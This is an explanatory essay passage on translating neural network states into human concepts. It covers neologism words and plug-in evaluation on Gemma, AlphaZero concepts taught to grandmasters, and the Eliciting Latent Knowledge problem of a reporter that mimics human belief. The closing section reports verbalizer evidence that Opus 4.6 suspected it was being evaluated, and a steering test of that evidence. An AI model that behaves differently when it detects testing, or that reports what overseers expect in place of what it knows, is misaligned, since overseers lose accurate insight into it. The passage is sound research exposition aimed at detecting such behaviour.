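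A third word stood for what Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers had the model rate its own answers out of 5 and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma's ratings later averaged 3.8 for answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 for answers requested as the opposite. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. A person could use this word to get answers that Gemma rates highly and still have to guess why it does.

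Later work asked the model to define the new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained seven words on a newer and smaller Gemma model, for such things as flattery, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. They then questioned the model about each word, put its definition in place of the word, and measured whether the definition had the same effect. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The score is the share of the distance covered between the model's normal behaviour and the examples used in training:

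score = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal).

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Its answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which is about 65% of the way from the normal average to the training average. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it means brevity to both models but not to people.

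On average across all seven words, the new word itself scored 92%, a longer definition 83%, and the best single synonym 39%. Gemini produced the definitions by summarizing Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each word, so they aren't Gemma's work alone. Their scores varied widely, from 32% for the word that makes the model say "like" very often to 127% for the word for wrong answers, more than the training examples themselves.

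The synonyms give another reason for caution. The researchers had initialized the new word for using "like" with the numbers that represent "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These apparently reflect the word's starting point rather than the meaning it later acquired.

Plug-in evaluation also measures whether a definition works on a machine, and both definitions and new words can work on a machine without making sense to a person. One new word was used to request answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. It succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the request instead. People can use the word without knowing what makes an answer probable to Gemini, and using it doesn't reveal what the answers have in common.

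### Teaching by example

People can also learn a concept without a definition, as children learn what a dog is. In the study of AlphaZero and the four grandmasters, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse ones it had considered. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the stronger one in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those directions didn't seem specific to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

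The grandmasters first tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
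| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With only four people and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, the new puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues checked for this when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, which improved it much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

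The method doesn't produce a written description, and the researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying. In one position where most players would continue attacking the king, AlphaZero retreated its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, which is much too vague to help a strong player choose a move.

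The study therefore gives some support to the optimists' claim that people can learn concepts from machines, but less to the idea that anyone can put those concepts into words. It also leaves open whether grandmasters learn to reason as AlphaZero does, since a grandmaster who finds its move in a new position may have chosen it for different reasons.

### How to check a translation

Any translation of a network's states could fail in a way that is hard to notice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the picture looks normal, but the AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

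Researchers could train a second system, a *reporter*, to answer questions about the diamond from the AI's internal states, rewarding it for correct answers when people know the truth. The result could be a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI's states contain, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right, so the training rewards them equally. Their answers differ when the photograph fools the person, which is when people most need an honest report.

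Scoring a label on ordinary text has the same weakness. If one feature stands for "the diamond is safe" and another for "the picture shows a diamond", both labels will predict the activity of either feature very well until somebody tampers with the camera. To tell the two apart, researchers have to include cases of tampering they have arranged themselves.

Rebuilding an activation from the text is a somewhat better test, because a text that leaves out the theft should give a less accurate reconstruction. But the drop in accuracy may be tiny if the theft accounts for little of the variance. The summaries used for practice were close to a simulator's output, since Claude wrote them by reading the passages and guessing what a model would be tracking. The rise from 0.3 or 0.4 to at least 0.6 suggests that the final texts contain more information than those summaries did, though part of the rise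 could come from improvements in the reconstructor.

The edited rhyme shows that the reconstructor can write a state that affects the model, but not that the verbalizer had read the original state correctly. Even if the verbalizer had mentioned a rabbit only because it guessed that one would come next, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" would still have produced a difference that pushed the model towards mice.

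Plug-in evaluation can catch a definition that sounds right to people but doesn't work. Gemma produced "detailed" as a synonym for the word that meant a long answer. Most people would accept that synonym, but asking for "a detailed answer" made the answers slightly shorter (a score of −6%). But the test measures only a definition's effect on answers, so it wouldn't show whether the definition described the process behind them.

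The chess puzzles come closer to the case of the stolen diamond, because they include positions that strong players get wrong. The first grandmaster initially solved none of his twelve, so teaching that only repeated what he already believed wouldn't have helped him. But the researchers could mark his answers against AlphaZero's moves, whereas a reporter on the diamond would be most useful when there was nothing to check its answer against.

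Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbalizer to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. According to Anthropic, its texts showed such signs on 26% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A human simulator could produce the same contrast by recognizing the style of a test question and writing what an informed reader would conclude. The most promising test is therefore to change the model's internal state while keeping the question the same.

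The researchers therefore found a direction in the model's activations by comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar prompt that wasn't about being tested. On all six sets of questions, signs of suspicion became more frequent when they added this direction to the activations and less frequent when they subtracted it. If the verbalizer had described only what a reader of the question would think, its reports shouldn't have changed, because the question was the same. The test isn't perfect, because changing the activations also affected the model's answers, and the verbalizer was reading activations from those answers. The test also works only for something researchers already know how to change, so it can't yet check a report about a concept that nobody has identified.
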